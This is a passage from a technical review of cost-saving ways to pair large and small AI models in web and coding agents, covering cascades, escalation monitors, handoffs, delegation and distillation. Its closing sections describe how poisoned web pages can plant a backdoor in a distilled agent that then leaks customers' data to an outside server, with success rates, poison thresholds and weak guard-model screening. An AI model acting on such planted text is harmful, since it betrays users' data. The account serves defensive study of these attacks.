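| EvoCUA-8B | – | 43.3% | $0.022 | 2.6 | – |
| – | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% | $0.881 | 6.4 | 100% |
| – | Kimi K2.5 | 60.1% | $0.132 | 8.3 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3% | $0.423 | 5.2 | 61.6% |
| EvoCUA-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | $0.224 | 4.1 | 39.4% |
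| Qwen3-VL-8B | Kimi K2.5 | 59.3% | $0.078 | 6.5 | 62.6% |
| EvoCUA-8B | Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 | 4.5 | 40.5% |

Kimi K2.5 alone was cheaper and more accurate than both cascades built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wei and colleagues' largest reported saving, 74.6%, comes from having EvoCUA-8B act first and Claude take over when needed. Using Kimi alone instead of Claude would have saved 85% and completed slightly more tasks, although Kimi takes longer per request.

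A cascade can still be worth using after that change. EvoCUA-8B with Kimi cost 61% less than Kimi alone and scored 1.9 points lower. If we take the web scores at face value, switching from GPT-5 mini to the AgentTrek and GPT-5.2 cascade costs about $4 for each extra task completed, and switching from the cascade to GPT-5.2 alone costs nearly $10 for each further task. The cascade is therefore the best of the three for a business that values a completed task between those amounts.

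The other reason to use a cascade is the lack of a good mid-priced model. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) paired each of four small models with Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld. Opus alone completed 72.9% of the tasks at $0.51. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by then an old model, completed 59.2% at $0.40. The four cascades completed between 66.0% and 73.7% at $0.35 to $0.41. All four completed more tasks than Sonnet, and three also cost less. The best pair saved only 19% over Opus alone. About a third of its cost was for the small model and a separate manager, also run on a strong model, that split each task into parts and checked them.

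In the same study, Wang and colleagues ran the released stuck and milestone monitors with EvoCUA-8B and Opus 5. The agent completed 58.4% of the tasks at $0.28, with half of the tasks handed to Opus. With 45% of the tasks handed to Opus at random, it completed 60.0% at $0.30. The monitors may therefore be poor at selecting which tasks to hand over when paired with a new large model, although the test comes from the developers of a competing method.

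### Other ways to decide when to switch

Instead of training monitors, a developer can ask the acting model whether it is getting anywhere. In Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollab*, the model ends every step with a short reason and a verdict of true or false on whether it has made progress. If the verdict is false, a larger model takes over for a limited number of steps:

B = min(Bₘₐₓ, B₀ + k × l)

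where l counts the false verdicts in a row. With both B₀ and k set to 2, the first false verdict gives the large model up to four steps and the second gives it six. Longer rescues after repeated failure reduce the number of switches, and with it the history that each model has to read afresh.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 289 Chinese web-research questions, which require searching and reading but not filling in forms or clicking buttons. The two models together answered 33.9% correctly, compared with 34.6% for the large model alone and 18.3% for the small model alone. They ran 1.36 times as fast as the large model. Asking for a verdict only every five steps lowered the score to 31.8%.

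Models that were weaker at following instructions also assessed their own progress less accurately. The rate of false claims of progress was about 3% in one agent system and 7% in another. In both, the model corrected at least 95% of these errors at the next step. In a research task, that delay wastes one search, but on a shopping site the agent may have placed the order before the error is corrected.

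A trained step classifier picks the model before a step runs instead of afterwards. *AgentRouter* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) assigns each step to one of four price tiers, using features such as the type of work, the number of tool calls and the required output format. To train the classifier, Paul and Nandy ran every step on all four tiers and labelled it with the cheapest one that came within 2% of the top tier's quality. Only 14% of the steps needed the top tier. On 2,400 test tasks, the classifier cut costs by 71.8% and kept 97.3% of the quality.

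This result carries over poorly to web agents. The tasks were document analysis, coding, research and data analysis, and the method assumes that someone can list the steps in advance, but a web agent learns its next step when the page loads. The system in the test also reran failed steps on the top model when a result was too poor according to the answer key, which a deployed system wouldn't have. This happened in fewer than 4% of the tasks, so it explains only a small part of the result.

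Confidence scores are the cheapest signal, because a model already computes a probability for each word or action it produces. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents*, propose accepting a small model's click if its average probability is high enough and calling a larger model otherwise. If α is the share of actions that go to the large model, the saving per action is

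(1 − α)(1 − c_S / c_L) − α × c_probe / c_L

where c_S and c_L are the costs of an action by each model and c_probe is the cost of the small model's rejected attempt. With a small model at a tenth of the price, a probe at a hundredth of the price of a large-model action or a tenth, and α at 20%, the saving is about 70%. At the 56% that GPT-5.2 took in the AgentTrek cascade, it is closer to 35%. Liu and colleagues put the possible saving at 78%, but they projected this from published scores for finding items on a screen and didn't run an agent.

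*GUI-JEPA* (2026) describes a small model for phone screens that scores the possible actions and passes a step to a 7-billion-parameter agent when its top two scores are close. In a test on single steps from recorded runs, the small model handled the half of the steps it was most confident about. The pair chose correctly on 69.7% of steps, compared with 70.9% for the larger agent alone.

Confidence looks much less useful while an agent is running. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The *GUI-JEPA* scores reached at least 0.74. Wang and colleagues found that, during OSWorld runs, the best measures based on output probabilities reached only 0.49 for one small model and 0.54 for another.

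LEASH uses the small model's hidden states instead, the internal values it computes while producing an action. It compares them with states from the model's own past successes and failures:

u(h) = d²(h, successes) − d²(h, failures)

where d is a distance adjusted for how the values normally vary. A high u means that the current state looks more like a failure, and the large model then keeps control until the end of the task. During runs this reached 0.61 and 0.58 for the same two models, which is better but still weak. Before the first action it reached 0.75 and 0.60, so an early choice does have some value, and LEASH makes one before it starts watching the steps. Timing mattered too. On the tasks that LEASH escalated most often, it completed 64.6% at $0.67, while switching at shuffled times completed 60.4% at $0.79.

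*Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests the use of confidence on live web tasks, mostly with one model rather than two. Small add-on classifiers choose an action directly from the model's internal state, and the model writes out an action in the usual way only when their confidence is low. On 174 WebArena tasks, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 12.5% to 13.8% and more than halved the text it had to write. The whole gain came from the 47 tasks that resembled training tasks. On the other 127, success fell from 4.2% to 3.4%.

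None of these signals reflects what the next click would do. *Coati* (2026), a phone agent, adds a check before any button that submits, sends or pays. Its fast model checks the screen once for every required value. If one is missing, the agent passes the step and the name of the missing value to a stronger model. Such buttons are rare, so this adds about one call to the fast model per task. A web agent could use the same rule before "Save" in the address change, though a check for missing values would not catch a complete address in the wrong form.

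Escalation also wastes money on tasks where the large model can't help. LEASH estimates whether the small model will fail, not whether the large one would do better, and in AgentCollab the failed tasks relied more heavily on the large model than the successful ones did. A cap on large-model steps limits the waste but doesn't identify which tasks the agent should give up on.

### Why recorded runs misjudge a switch

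Live tests of model switching are expensive, so researchers often use recorded runs. They take a finished run by one model, insert another model's recorded output at some step, and assume the rest of the run would have stayed the same. That assumption is doubtful for an agent, because a different action leads to a different page.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured the problem on coding tasks with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. She stopped recorded runs 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the files as they were at that point, and let either the other model or the same model continue live. The same-model runs show how much a run changes without a switch.

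The first action after an early switch differed from the recording in about three-quarters of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. After an early switch, 3% of the later recorded states remained valid if the larger model took over and 8% if the smaller one did. After a late switch, 34% to 39% remained valid.

Gonuguntla then used the recordings to predict whether each switch would lead to a solved task. The predictions agreed with the live result at least 96% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successes that followed a switch and included two that never happened. With so few successes, the study can't show how badly replay would rank good routers. A web page responds to clicks much as a code folder responds to commands, so the problem should carry over to web agents, but these figures don't show how large it would be there.

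This affects how far to trust the savings described above. The WebArena and OSWorld results for Wei and colleagues and for LEASH come from live runs, in which the large model had to continue from whatever state the small one had left. The *GUI-JEPA* score comes from recorded steps that each start from a screen reached by a correct run, so it doesn't test the cascade when it is most needed, after the small model has already gone wrong.

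## A large model that plans and delegates to a small one

Unlike a cascade, which tries the small model first, this arrangement starts with the large model, which works out an approach and then passes work down. The large model can do the first part of a task and leave the rest to a small model, write a plan for a small model to carry out, or keep control of the task and hand out subtasks. In the address change, the large model might find the order page and leave the form to the small one. Starting with the large model makes sense if deciding what to do takes more skill than doing it.

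### Handing over partway through

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders, large model first and small model first, on the same tasks. The tasks came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks in real software projects, and Terminal-Bench, a mix of command-line jobs. Each run had a single handoff, after which the second model continued to the end. The small model in the main comparison was Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a workstation.

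The researchers first let one model finish each task alone. They then replayed its actions up to 30% or 75% of the way through, which restored the files as they were at that point, and let the other model continue from those files. The second model also received the first model's record of commands and results in one of two ways. In-context transfer puts the whole record into the second model's prompt, while log-file transfer saves it in a file that the model can search as needed.

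The table shows success rates and costs per task on DeepSWE, where Qwen alone completed 29.2% of tasks. The small-first columns use log-file transfer. The large-first columns use in-context transfer for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and log-file transfer for GPT-5.6 Sol. The costs include nothing for running Qwen.

| Large model | Alone | Small first, switch at 30% | Small first, switch at 75% | Large first, switch at 30% | Large first, switch at 75% |
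|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 61.1%, $3.16 | 62.8%, $2.93 | 53.1%, $1.87 | 61.1%, $0.56 | 62.8%, $2.07 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5%, $4.73 | 62.0%, $4.45 | 50.4%, $2.52 | 69.9%, $1.11 | 76.1%, $3.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1%, $5.32 | 70.8%, $5.00 | 67.3%, $5.74 | 56.6%, $1.25 | 67.3%, $3.65 |

When Kimi did the first 30% and Qwen finished, the pair cost less than a quarter as much as Kimi alone, and the task completion rate was about 4 points lower. When Qwen went first instead, the pair cost almost as much as Kimi alone, and the completion rate was 11 points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception because it kept its accuracy when Qwen went first. However, that order saved only 6% with an early switch. With a late switch, the pair cost more than GPT-5.6 Sol alone, even with Qwen's work counted as free.

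A large model can complete fewer tasks at a higher cost when it takes over with the small model's whole record instead of the log file. When Kimi took over from Qwen at 75%, it completed 37.2% of the tasks at $5.76 with the whole record in its prompt, compared with 50.4% at $2.52 with the log file. The small model seems to benefit from the large one's record. After Kimi's first 30%, Qwen completed 69.9% with the record in its prompt and 56.6% with the log file. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were mixed, possibly because its record doesn't include its full reasoning, which leaves Qwen less to use.

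Li and colleagues also looked at tasks that Qwen failed after an early handoff but completed after a later one. Between those two points, the large model had usually produced a working draft, tested it and narrowed the remaining work to a specific problem. Telling the large model to hand over at such a point didn't work well. Kimi never did, GLM did on 6 of the 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did every time but still cost $3.75 per task. The researchers therefore trained AgentBaton, a separate 2-billion-parameter model that reads the record after every turn and decides whether to switch. They trained it on 4,000 runs in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had marked the earliest suitable point for a handoff.

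With the detector, costs fell by an average of 65.9% across 11 pairs of models and both benchmarks. Kimi followed by Qwen completed 72.6% of the DeepSWE tasks at $1.28. But in 10 of the 22 comparisons, the pair lost at least 5% of the large model's accuracy. The detector seems to matter less than the order of the models. When Kimi switched to Qwen after a fixed number of turns instead, the pair completed three fewer tasks (69.9%) at $1.15. That difference could easily be chance, since GLM alone scored 61.1% in one set of runs and 69.0% in another at the same effort setting.

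As with the cascades, one cheap model is sometimes the better choice. GPT-5.6 Luna alone completed 60.2% of the DeepSWE tasks at $0.40, while GLM followed by Qwen completed 58.4% at $0.49. On Terminal-Bench, Luna alone scored 82.2% at $0.07, while Kimi followed by Luna scored 80.9% at $0.62. But on the harder DeepSWE tasks, Kimi followed by Luna reached 77.0% at $1.58, which neither model matched alone. Starting with a large model is most useful when the small one would struggle to begin the task but can finish it.

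### Why small-first cascades can still work on the web

These results seem to conflict with the cascade that Wei and colleagues tested on WebArena Verified, in which a small model went first and monitors called GPT-5.2 when needed. One way to compare them is by the share of the gap between the two models that a pair recovers:

recovered share = (pair − small alone) / (large alone − small alone)

where each term is a success rate. The cascade of AgentTrek-32B and GPT-5.2 recovered about 96%. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured the same share for both orders on several kinds of task. The second model received the full record, and the switch came at preset points.

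| Task | Models | Small first | Large first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported software problems | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 | 47% | 50% |
| Fixing reported software problems | GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 36% | 79% |
| Requests whose details arrive gradually | Claude pair | 86% | 31% |
| Web research questions | GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 96% | 57% |

For both pairs of models, the better order changed with the task, although the switching rule stayed much the same. The type of task therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy. A programming task usually gives the whole problem at the start, and the early work of finding the right code and choosing a fix shapes the rest. Web tasks often reveal details late, so only the model that acts last can solve the whole problem. For example, if an online shop rejects the postcode when the agent clicks "Save", a large model that handled only the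 first page can't help.

Triggers have more effect on cost. A preset switch brings in the large model on every task still running, including those that the small model would have completed. The monitors in the WebArena cascade left 27% of the tasks entirely to the small model. (This also flatters the cascade's 96% a little, since Ganz and colleagues counted only tasks that reached the switch.)

A long record also makes escalation more expensive. Haiku took about 80 steps per programming task, and each later step by Opus cost 2.2 times as much with Haiku's full record in the prompt as with a summary. Escalating with the full record cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90. Web tasks in the cascade tests lasted only about ten steps, so the large model had a much shorter record to read.

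The choice of models also matters. Qwen alone completes 69.7% of Terminal-Bench tasks, a far higher share than on DeepSWE. Li and colleagues found that Qwen followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 30% completed 89.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks at $0.87, slightly better and cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

None of these studies ran both orders on websites where the agent has to click and fill in forms. In web research, the closest test, the small-first order was more accurate but cost more than using the large model throughout. The large-first order kept 77% of the small model's cost advantage.

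### When the large model only writes a plan

In a planner-executor split, one model writes the plan and another chooses the individual clicks. A plan gives the second model less to work from than a half-finished task does. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested planning on 500 mathematics problems in *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning*. Short plans from GPT-4o-mini raised the small Llama-3B's accuracy from 42.8% to 53.0%, about a third of the way to GPT-4o-mini's own 73.8%. Plans from the even smaller Llama-1B lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 69.6%.

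On websites, small models often fail even with a good plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave models 104 tasks on live sites, with plans prepared from experts' notes on the essential steps. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not exist. Plans that GPT-5 nano wrote itself in a formal planning language worked almost as well as the experts' plans, so a better planner would probably have added little. Revising the plan once after a failed step helped much more, but the planner must still be available when the executor gets stuck.

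In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner and executor. They used 158 WebArena tasks that agents without a separate planner had failed in all 25 attempts. The planner saw the request and the first page, and never revised its plan. When plans were written as lists of subgoals, the average share of tasks solved at least once in five tries ranged from 3.6% to 8.4% depending on the executor, but only from 5.3% to 7.0% depending on the planner.

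The best pair in that study, with GPT-4.1 mini planning and Gemini acting, solved 10.7% of the tasks at least once. It succeeded in about 5.0% of all attempts, compared with about 5.5% for Gemini working from its own plans in narrative form. Mixing models therefore had no clear benefit. But all three models are much weaker than today's strongest, so the test doesn't show what a much better planner would add.

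*Prune4Web* describes an agent that located page elements well but spent 25 steps in a loop because its plan for finding a list of popular television shows was wrong. Such examples don't show how often planning fails, and the two larger comparisons suggest that small agents fail more tasks because of execution mistakes than planning mistakes.

A fixed plan also makes recovery harder. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), an agent that chose each step as it went recovered from errors more often than one that planned everything in advance.

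Ordinary software can take the place of a weak executor. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes a system that keeps a map of how a site works, writes a complete program in one planning step and runs it with little further reasoning. It completed 91.2% of its WebArena tasks at an eighth of the cost of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Faulty tasks limit scores on the original benchmark to about 80%, so this result probably comes from repaired or selected tasks. The approach suits sites that the agent visits often, because the map costs money to build.

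The small model can also be used only to find the right spot on the screen. In *BiGrounder* (2026), the planner for an Android phone looks at the screen and describes the next operation in words, and a separate model turns the description into a tap or a swipe. The planner still processes every screen, so the main benefit is probably more accurate clicking rather than lower cost.

*JarvisGUI* (2026) uses a similar split, and one of its locating models is prompted to guess the most likely element when unsure. If the requested button is missing from the page, that model will click something else. The planner then has to detect the mistake from the next screen, which is why the BiGrounder instructions include a warning not to rely on the record of earlier operations.

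### Keeping the large model in charge

In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), a large model, GPT-6.1-Sol, manages the whole task and delegates searching, reading and testing to a small model on local hardware. The large model writes a short brief for each subtask. A sub-agent running on the small model works in its own loop with a fresh context and returns only its final report. This keeps the sub-agent's search results and file contents out of the large model's prompt, but on the longer coding tasks it reduced the tool output that reached the large model by only 11% to 24%. The large model makes the main code changes and gives the final answer.

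The table compares GPT-6.1-Sol alone with GPT-6.1-Sol assisted by Qwen3.8-27B. The costs are for GPT-6.1-Sol only.

| Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with Qwen | Cost per task alone | Cost per task with Qwen | Share of cost remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 | 46 | $0.244 | $0.108 | 44% |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 | 63 | $0.617 | $0.227 | 37% |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 | 29 | $2.110 | $0.704 | 33% |
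| Search questions (694) | 663 | 663 | $0.091 | $0.037 | 41% |

The equal scores are more convincing for search than for coding, where 50 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points. But GPT-6.1-Sol answered 96% of the search questions on its own, so harder questions might reveal a loss.

An even smaller model worked nearly as well. With MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 30 of the DeepSWE tasks at 34% of the cost. On its own, MiniCPM5-2B solved none of the 30 that Gu and Lin gave it. The pair's result depended on instructing the large model to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. Without these instructions, the pair solved only 22 tasks, seven fewer than GPT-6.1-Sol alone. The instructions accounted for about three-fifths of the DeepSWE saving and also reduced the number of steps the large model took.

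Savings also depend on how the large model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans more before acting and does less routine work, so delegation only reduced its cost to 69% of what it was without delegation. Delegation also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 to 38 minutes, and short tasks took about twice as long.

In the search tests, sub-agents looked through stored document collections and returned an answer with quotations, sources and a confidence level. The program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited document, which catches invented quotations but not false statements in the document itself. GPT-6.1-Sol's cost fell to between 25% and 31% of its original level when it would otherwise have read whole documents, but only to 63% on a collection where a text search could return just the matching lines. Web agents usually read whole pages, so the larger saving is probably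 the better guide to what they would save.

The cost of renting Qwen could cancel much or all of the saving on search. Qwen made 194 calls per search question to save 5.4 cents of GPT-6.1-Sol's cost, or about 0.03 cents per call. At rental prices, its calls on the coding tasks would cost about 0.1 cents each, though search calls are probably cheaper because Qwen doesn't reason before answering. On the coding tasks, renting Qwen would add 3 to 10 cents per task, which still leaves a large saving.

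Searching documents also doesn't change them, but a sub-agent that fills in a form can change a customer's account. Under a web version of the same rule, the small model could find the order and read the form, but only the large model could click "Save".

### When coordination costs more than it saves

Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, work out when splitting a task is cheaper than giving it all to the large model. Let α be the number of tokens the pipeline writes divided by the number the large model would write alone. Let f be the share of the pipeline's tokens that the small model writes, and r the small model's price divided by the large model's. Counting only output tokens, the pipeline is cheaper if

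α × [(1 − f) + f × r] < 1

which is the same as

f > (α − 1) / [α × (1 − r)]

If α is 1/r or more, no division of the work can save money. For example, using a small model at a fifth of the large model's price saves nothing if the pipeline writes five times as much.

Web agents spend most of their money on input, so they need the longer version, which compares the pipeline's cost C_P with the large model's cost C_L:

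C_P / C_L = ρ × α_in × [(1 − f_in) + f_in × r_in] + (1 − ρ) × α_out × [(1 − f_out) + f_out × r_out]

Here ρ is the share of the large model's cost spent on input tokens when it works alone, and the labels "in" and "out" mark the values for input and output tokens.

At the prices used earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 completes the seven-step address change for 64 cents. Fable could instead read the first page and write a brief, have GPT-5 mini do the work in eight steps, and then read the last page to check the result. If every call uses 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, this pipeline uses 1.43 times as many tokens as Fable alone, but GPT-5 mini handles 80% of them. With ρ at 0.87, r_in at 0.03 and r_out at 0.05, the pipeline costs 0.32 times as much as Fable alone, or about 21 cents. If GPT-5 mini failed one time in four and Fable then repeated the whole task, the average cost would rise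 to about 37 cents, not counting any harm from a wrong address.

Now suppose GPT-5 mini reports back after each of its eight steps, and Fable reads the new page before each reply. Fable makes nine calls, two more than it would need to do the whole task itself. The pipeline uses 2.43 times as many tokens as Fable alone, and GPT-5 mini handles only 47% of them. The task costs about 85 cents, a third more than without delegation.

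Zettl and Gosmar measured a similar loss on 135 short programming tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 planned and reviewed, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code. When Opus filled all three roles, α was 2.95, so Haiku would have to write at least 68% of the tokens for the mixed pipeline to save money. Haiku wrote 74%, but it reasoned at greater length than Opus had in the same roles, which raised α to 4.10 and the threshold to 78%. The mixed pipeline cost 27% more than a single call to Opus, took 2.6 times as long and solved 8.1 percentage points fewer tasks. Sending the messages added only about 7 milliseconds per handoff. The expense came from each model reading and reasoning about the task again.

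Delegation tends to save more on longer tasks. In the Delegent coding tests, it cut the large model's cost to about 60% on tasks that the large model alone would have needed fewer than 25 calls to complete, though 11% of these tasks became more expensive. On tasks of more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter. Many web tasks are short by this standard, but delegation still saved a good deal on the search questions, which took only about eight calls each. For a web agent, the savings probably depend more on how many pages the small model reads in place of the large one than on the number of steps.

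### Bidding for tasks with short plans

A developer can also give each whole task to the cheapest model likely to complete it, instead of splitting every task. Choosing perfectly between Haiku and Opus would have solved 94.3% of the 135 programming tasks at half of Opus's cost per solved task. Choosing well is hard, though. When Zettl and Gosmar had Haiku read each task and pick a model, 28.8% of the runs it assigned to itself failed.

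Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, base the choice on plans rather than on the task description. Four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each write a short plan as a bid. The bid with the lowest score wins:

score = w_c × π × |s| − (w_h × H + Σⱼ wⱼ × γⱼ)

The first part estimates cost from the model's price per token π and the plan's length |s|, since longer plans usually lead to longer runs. The part in brackets estimates quality. H is the average uncertainty in the model's choice of words, which earlier work links to more informative reasoning, and γⱼ is a mark from 0 to 5 given by model j. Each of the four models marks every plan, including its own. The weights w come from a set of training tasks.

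Any model cheaper than the provisional winner can revise its plan after seeing winning and losing plans from similar past auctions. The final winner carries out the whole task. The bidding adds less than 1% to the computing cost, because a plan is tiny compared with a full run.

On research questions, the auction reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone, and the average price per token fell by 42%. On coding, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.1% and the price fell by 25%. The saving per task may be smaller on easy tasks, where small models tend to use more tokens than large ones. A cascade that ran whole tasks on small models first answered 61.0% of the research questions correctly. Its average price was higher than that of the largest model alone because it often ran a task in full several times.

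The memory of past auctions records which plan won but not whether the task succeeded, so a small model could learn to write plans that score well without getting better at the tasks. Removing this memory lowered accuracy by only about one point, which suggests that most of the benefit came from comparing plans.

Choosing the right model matters more on harder tasks. On research tasks that take a person up to six seconds, the smallest model's success rate was 87% of the largest model's, but on those that take up to an hour it was only 25%. A web agent has to bid before it has seen most of the pages, so all four plans for the address change would probably look much the same.

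## Models that learn from each other's trajectories

Large and small models can also learn from each other's trajectories on earlier tasks. A developer can train a small model on these trajectories, which is a form of distillation, or store them so that a large model can look up similar tasks as examples. In both cases, the agent's next action depends partly on pages that a model read during earlier tasks, so a hostile page can affect tasks long after the agent has left it.

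### The AgentSymbiotic cycle

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiotic Cooperation for Web Agents*, combine both uses in a system called AgentSymbiotic, which they first released in 2025. The large model, Claude 3.5, carries out tasks on websites, and the researchers train a small model, such as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on the good trajectories. The small model then explores the websites itself and adds its trajectories to the store from which the large model retrieves examples for new tasks. The large model's new trajectories start the next round.

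The small model's exploration is useful because it often chooses different actions from the large model. It might reach the delivery address through the account settings instead of the order page. That route would help the large model with a shop whose order page has no "Change address" button.

Adding examples to prompts can be expensive, though. At the prices used earlier, the seven-step address change costs about 64 cents with Claude Fable 5.2. If the program adds one stored trajectory of the same length, with all seven pages, to every prompt, the model reads those 70,000 tokens once at full price and six more times from the cache, which doubles the cost. Shortened trajectories would cost less, and a small model trained on the same records doesn't need them in its prompts.

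### How the small model learns

A small model trained only on a large model's trajectories learns only from the pages the large model reached. The large model rarely opens the billing form by mistake, so the trajectories contain few examples of how to get back from it, which the small model will need. Researchers call this mismatch off-policy bias. It is common because most training for web agents uses fixed sets of records, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpAgent*.

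AgentSymbiotic reduces the mismatch with a method called speculative data synthesis, in which both models help to produce each training trajectory. At every step the small model proposes an action and the large model lists its K best candidates. The program executes

aₜ = the small model's action, if it is among the K candidates; otherwise the large model's action

Suppose K is 3 and the agent is on the shop's account page. The small model proposes clicking "Orders". The large model's candidates are searching for the order number, clicking "Orders" and opening the address book. The small model's choice is on the list, so the program clicks "Orders", even though the large model would have searched. On the order page, the small model proposes "Edit billing details", while the large model's candidates are "Change address", "Order details" and "Contact seller". The small model's choice is not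 on the list, so the program discards it and clicks "Change address".

The resulting trajectory stays close to the pages the small model would reach by itself, while the large model prevents the small model's clearest mistakes. A larger K lets through more of the small model's choices, including worse ones. The rule checks only whether the two models agree, so if a page misleads both in the same way, the harmful action goes into the training data.

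The small model also learns to predict each action together with the reason for it. A model that learns only from clicks can lose some of its ability to reason, and it may have trouble when a familiar button has a new label. A reason such as "the order has not shipped, so its address can still change" carries over more easily to pages with different labels.

### What the scores support

*Symbiotic Cooperation for Web Agents* reports these WebArena success rates. Claude's comparison score comes from AgentOccam, another web-agent framework, and the other models used a plain prompt.

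| Model | Comparison score | With AgentSymbiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.6% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 8.5% | 43.6% |
| Llama 1B | 2.4% | 24.1% |

These are early-2025 scores, and the best WebArena result has since reached 74.3%. At the time, the distilled Llama 8B matched Claude in AgentOccam and easily beat the best earlier small model in the comparison, a 22-billion-parameter model that scored 28.0%. (A privacy mode that switches between Claude and the small model scored 50.5%.)

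Zhang and colleagues call the relationship symbiotic, but the evidence that the large model benefits is much weaker. Claude gained 3.6 points, and chance could explain much of that gain. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points if both agents attempted all 812 WebArena tasks, and larger if they attempted fewer. The researchers also ran only a few rounds of the cycle and did not repeat the runs.

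Even a real gain need not come from the small model. Its contribution to the large model would be

contribution = success with both models' trajectories − success with the large model's own trajectories

The results table doesn't include Claude with only its own trajectories, so the 3.6 points combine the effects of having any examples, using the small model's examples, and other differences between AgentSymbiotic and AgentOccam.

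It is also unclear how well the method would work on new tasks. If some stored trajectories came from the test tasks, the large model could look up a worked answer and the small model could partly memorise it. A comparison with *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoned training data, suggests that the source of the trajectories matters a great deal. In that study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama learned from about 54,000 steps that a 70-billion-parameter model had recorded while exploring WebArena's sites without set tasks. The smaller model completed only 16.3% of a 165-task version of the benchmark. Claude 3.5 was probably a much better teacher, which could explain a good part of the gap. Developers should still keep the tasks that supply the trajectories separate from the test tasks if they want to know how a distilled agent will do on new work.

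### Bad records in the small model's weights

Suppose a seller's note on the order page causes the large model to send the customer's request to an outside server before it changes the address. The address still gets changed, so the trajectory may well count as good. The small model then trains on a page containing the note, followed by the harmful action. If it learns to connect the two, it becomes a tampered component with a backdoor and behaves normally until similar text appears.

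Boisvert and colleagues tested how much poisoned data this takes. They used WebArena and τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks that agents complete by calling software tools. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker supplies part of the training data, and the harmful action is sending the user's information to an outside server.

| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Share of clean data | Attack success |
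|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Just above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |

On τ-Bench, the effect appears suddenly between 80 and 100 examples. One bad trajectory is therefore unlikely to change a model trained on thousands of others, but a page that an exploring agent visits hundreds of times could.

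The attacker doesn't need access to the training data. In another experiment, the attacker controlled only some text on pages that the teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, visited while exploring. Other agents running on the same model wrote goals for the recorded runs and discarded runs that made little sense. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples, 2.3% of the training set, got through. The small model's task success rose from 0.6% before training to 16.3% afterwards, so the developer would have thought the data had helped. When the planted text appeared during testing, the model carried out the attacker's action in 91.7% of tasks.

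Before training, the same text had already worked on the small model as a plain prompt injection 41% of the time. On τ-Bench, the rate rose from 17% to 100%. Some of the WebArena increase may have little to do with the poisoned examples, because a model that completes fewer than 1% of its tasks may also be poor at carrying out an attacker's instructions. A student trained on clean trajectories would have been a better comparison.

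Screening the data with guard models helped only a little. Boisvert and colleagues tried four, and the best caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms, while the others each caught 7% or less. The best would still have left about 370 poisoned examples. Because 225 had a barely measurable effect and 454 worked almost every time, it is hard to say how much harm 370 would do.

The researchers took a model that had learned from heavily poisoned data and trained it further on a clean version of the same web data, but the backdoor attack still succeeded every time. They also tried reinforcement learning on τ-Bench, rewarding each completed task. Three rounds raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent can leak the customer's details and still finish the task, so rewarding completion does not discourage the leak. In a cycle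 like AgentSymbiotic's, a few clean rounds would probably not repair a tampered small model. The developer would then have to retrain from the original weights without the bad records.

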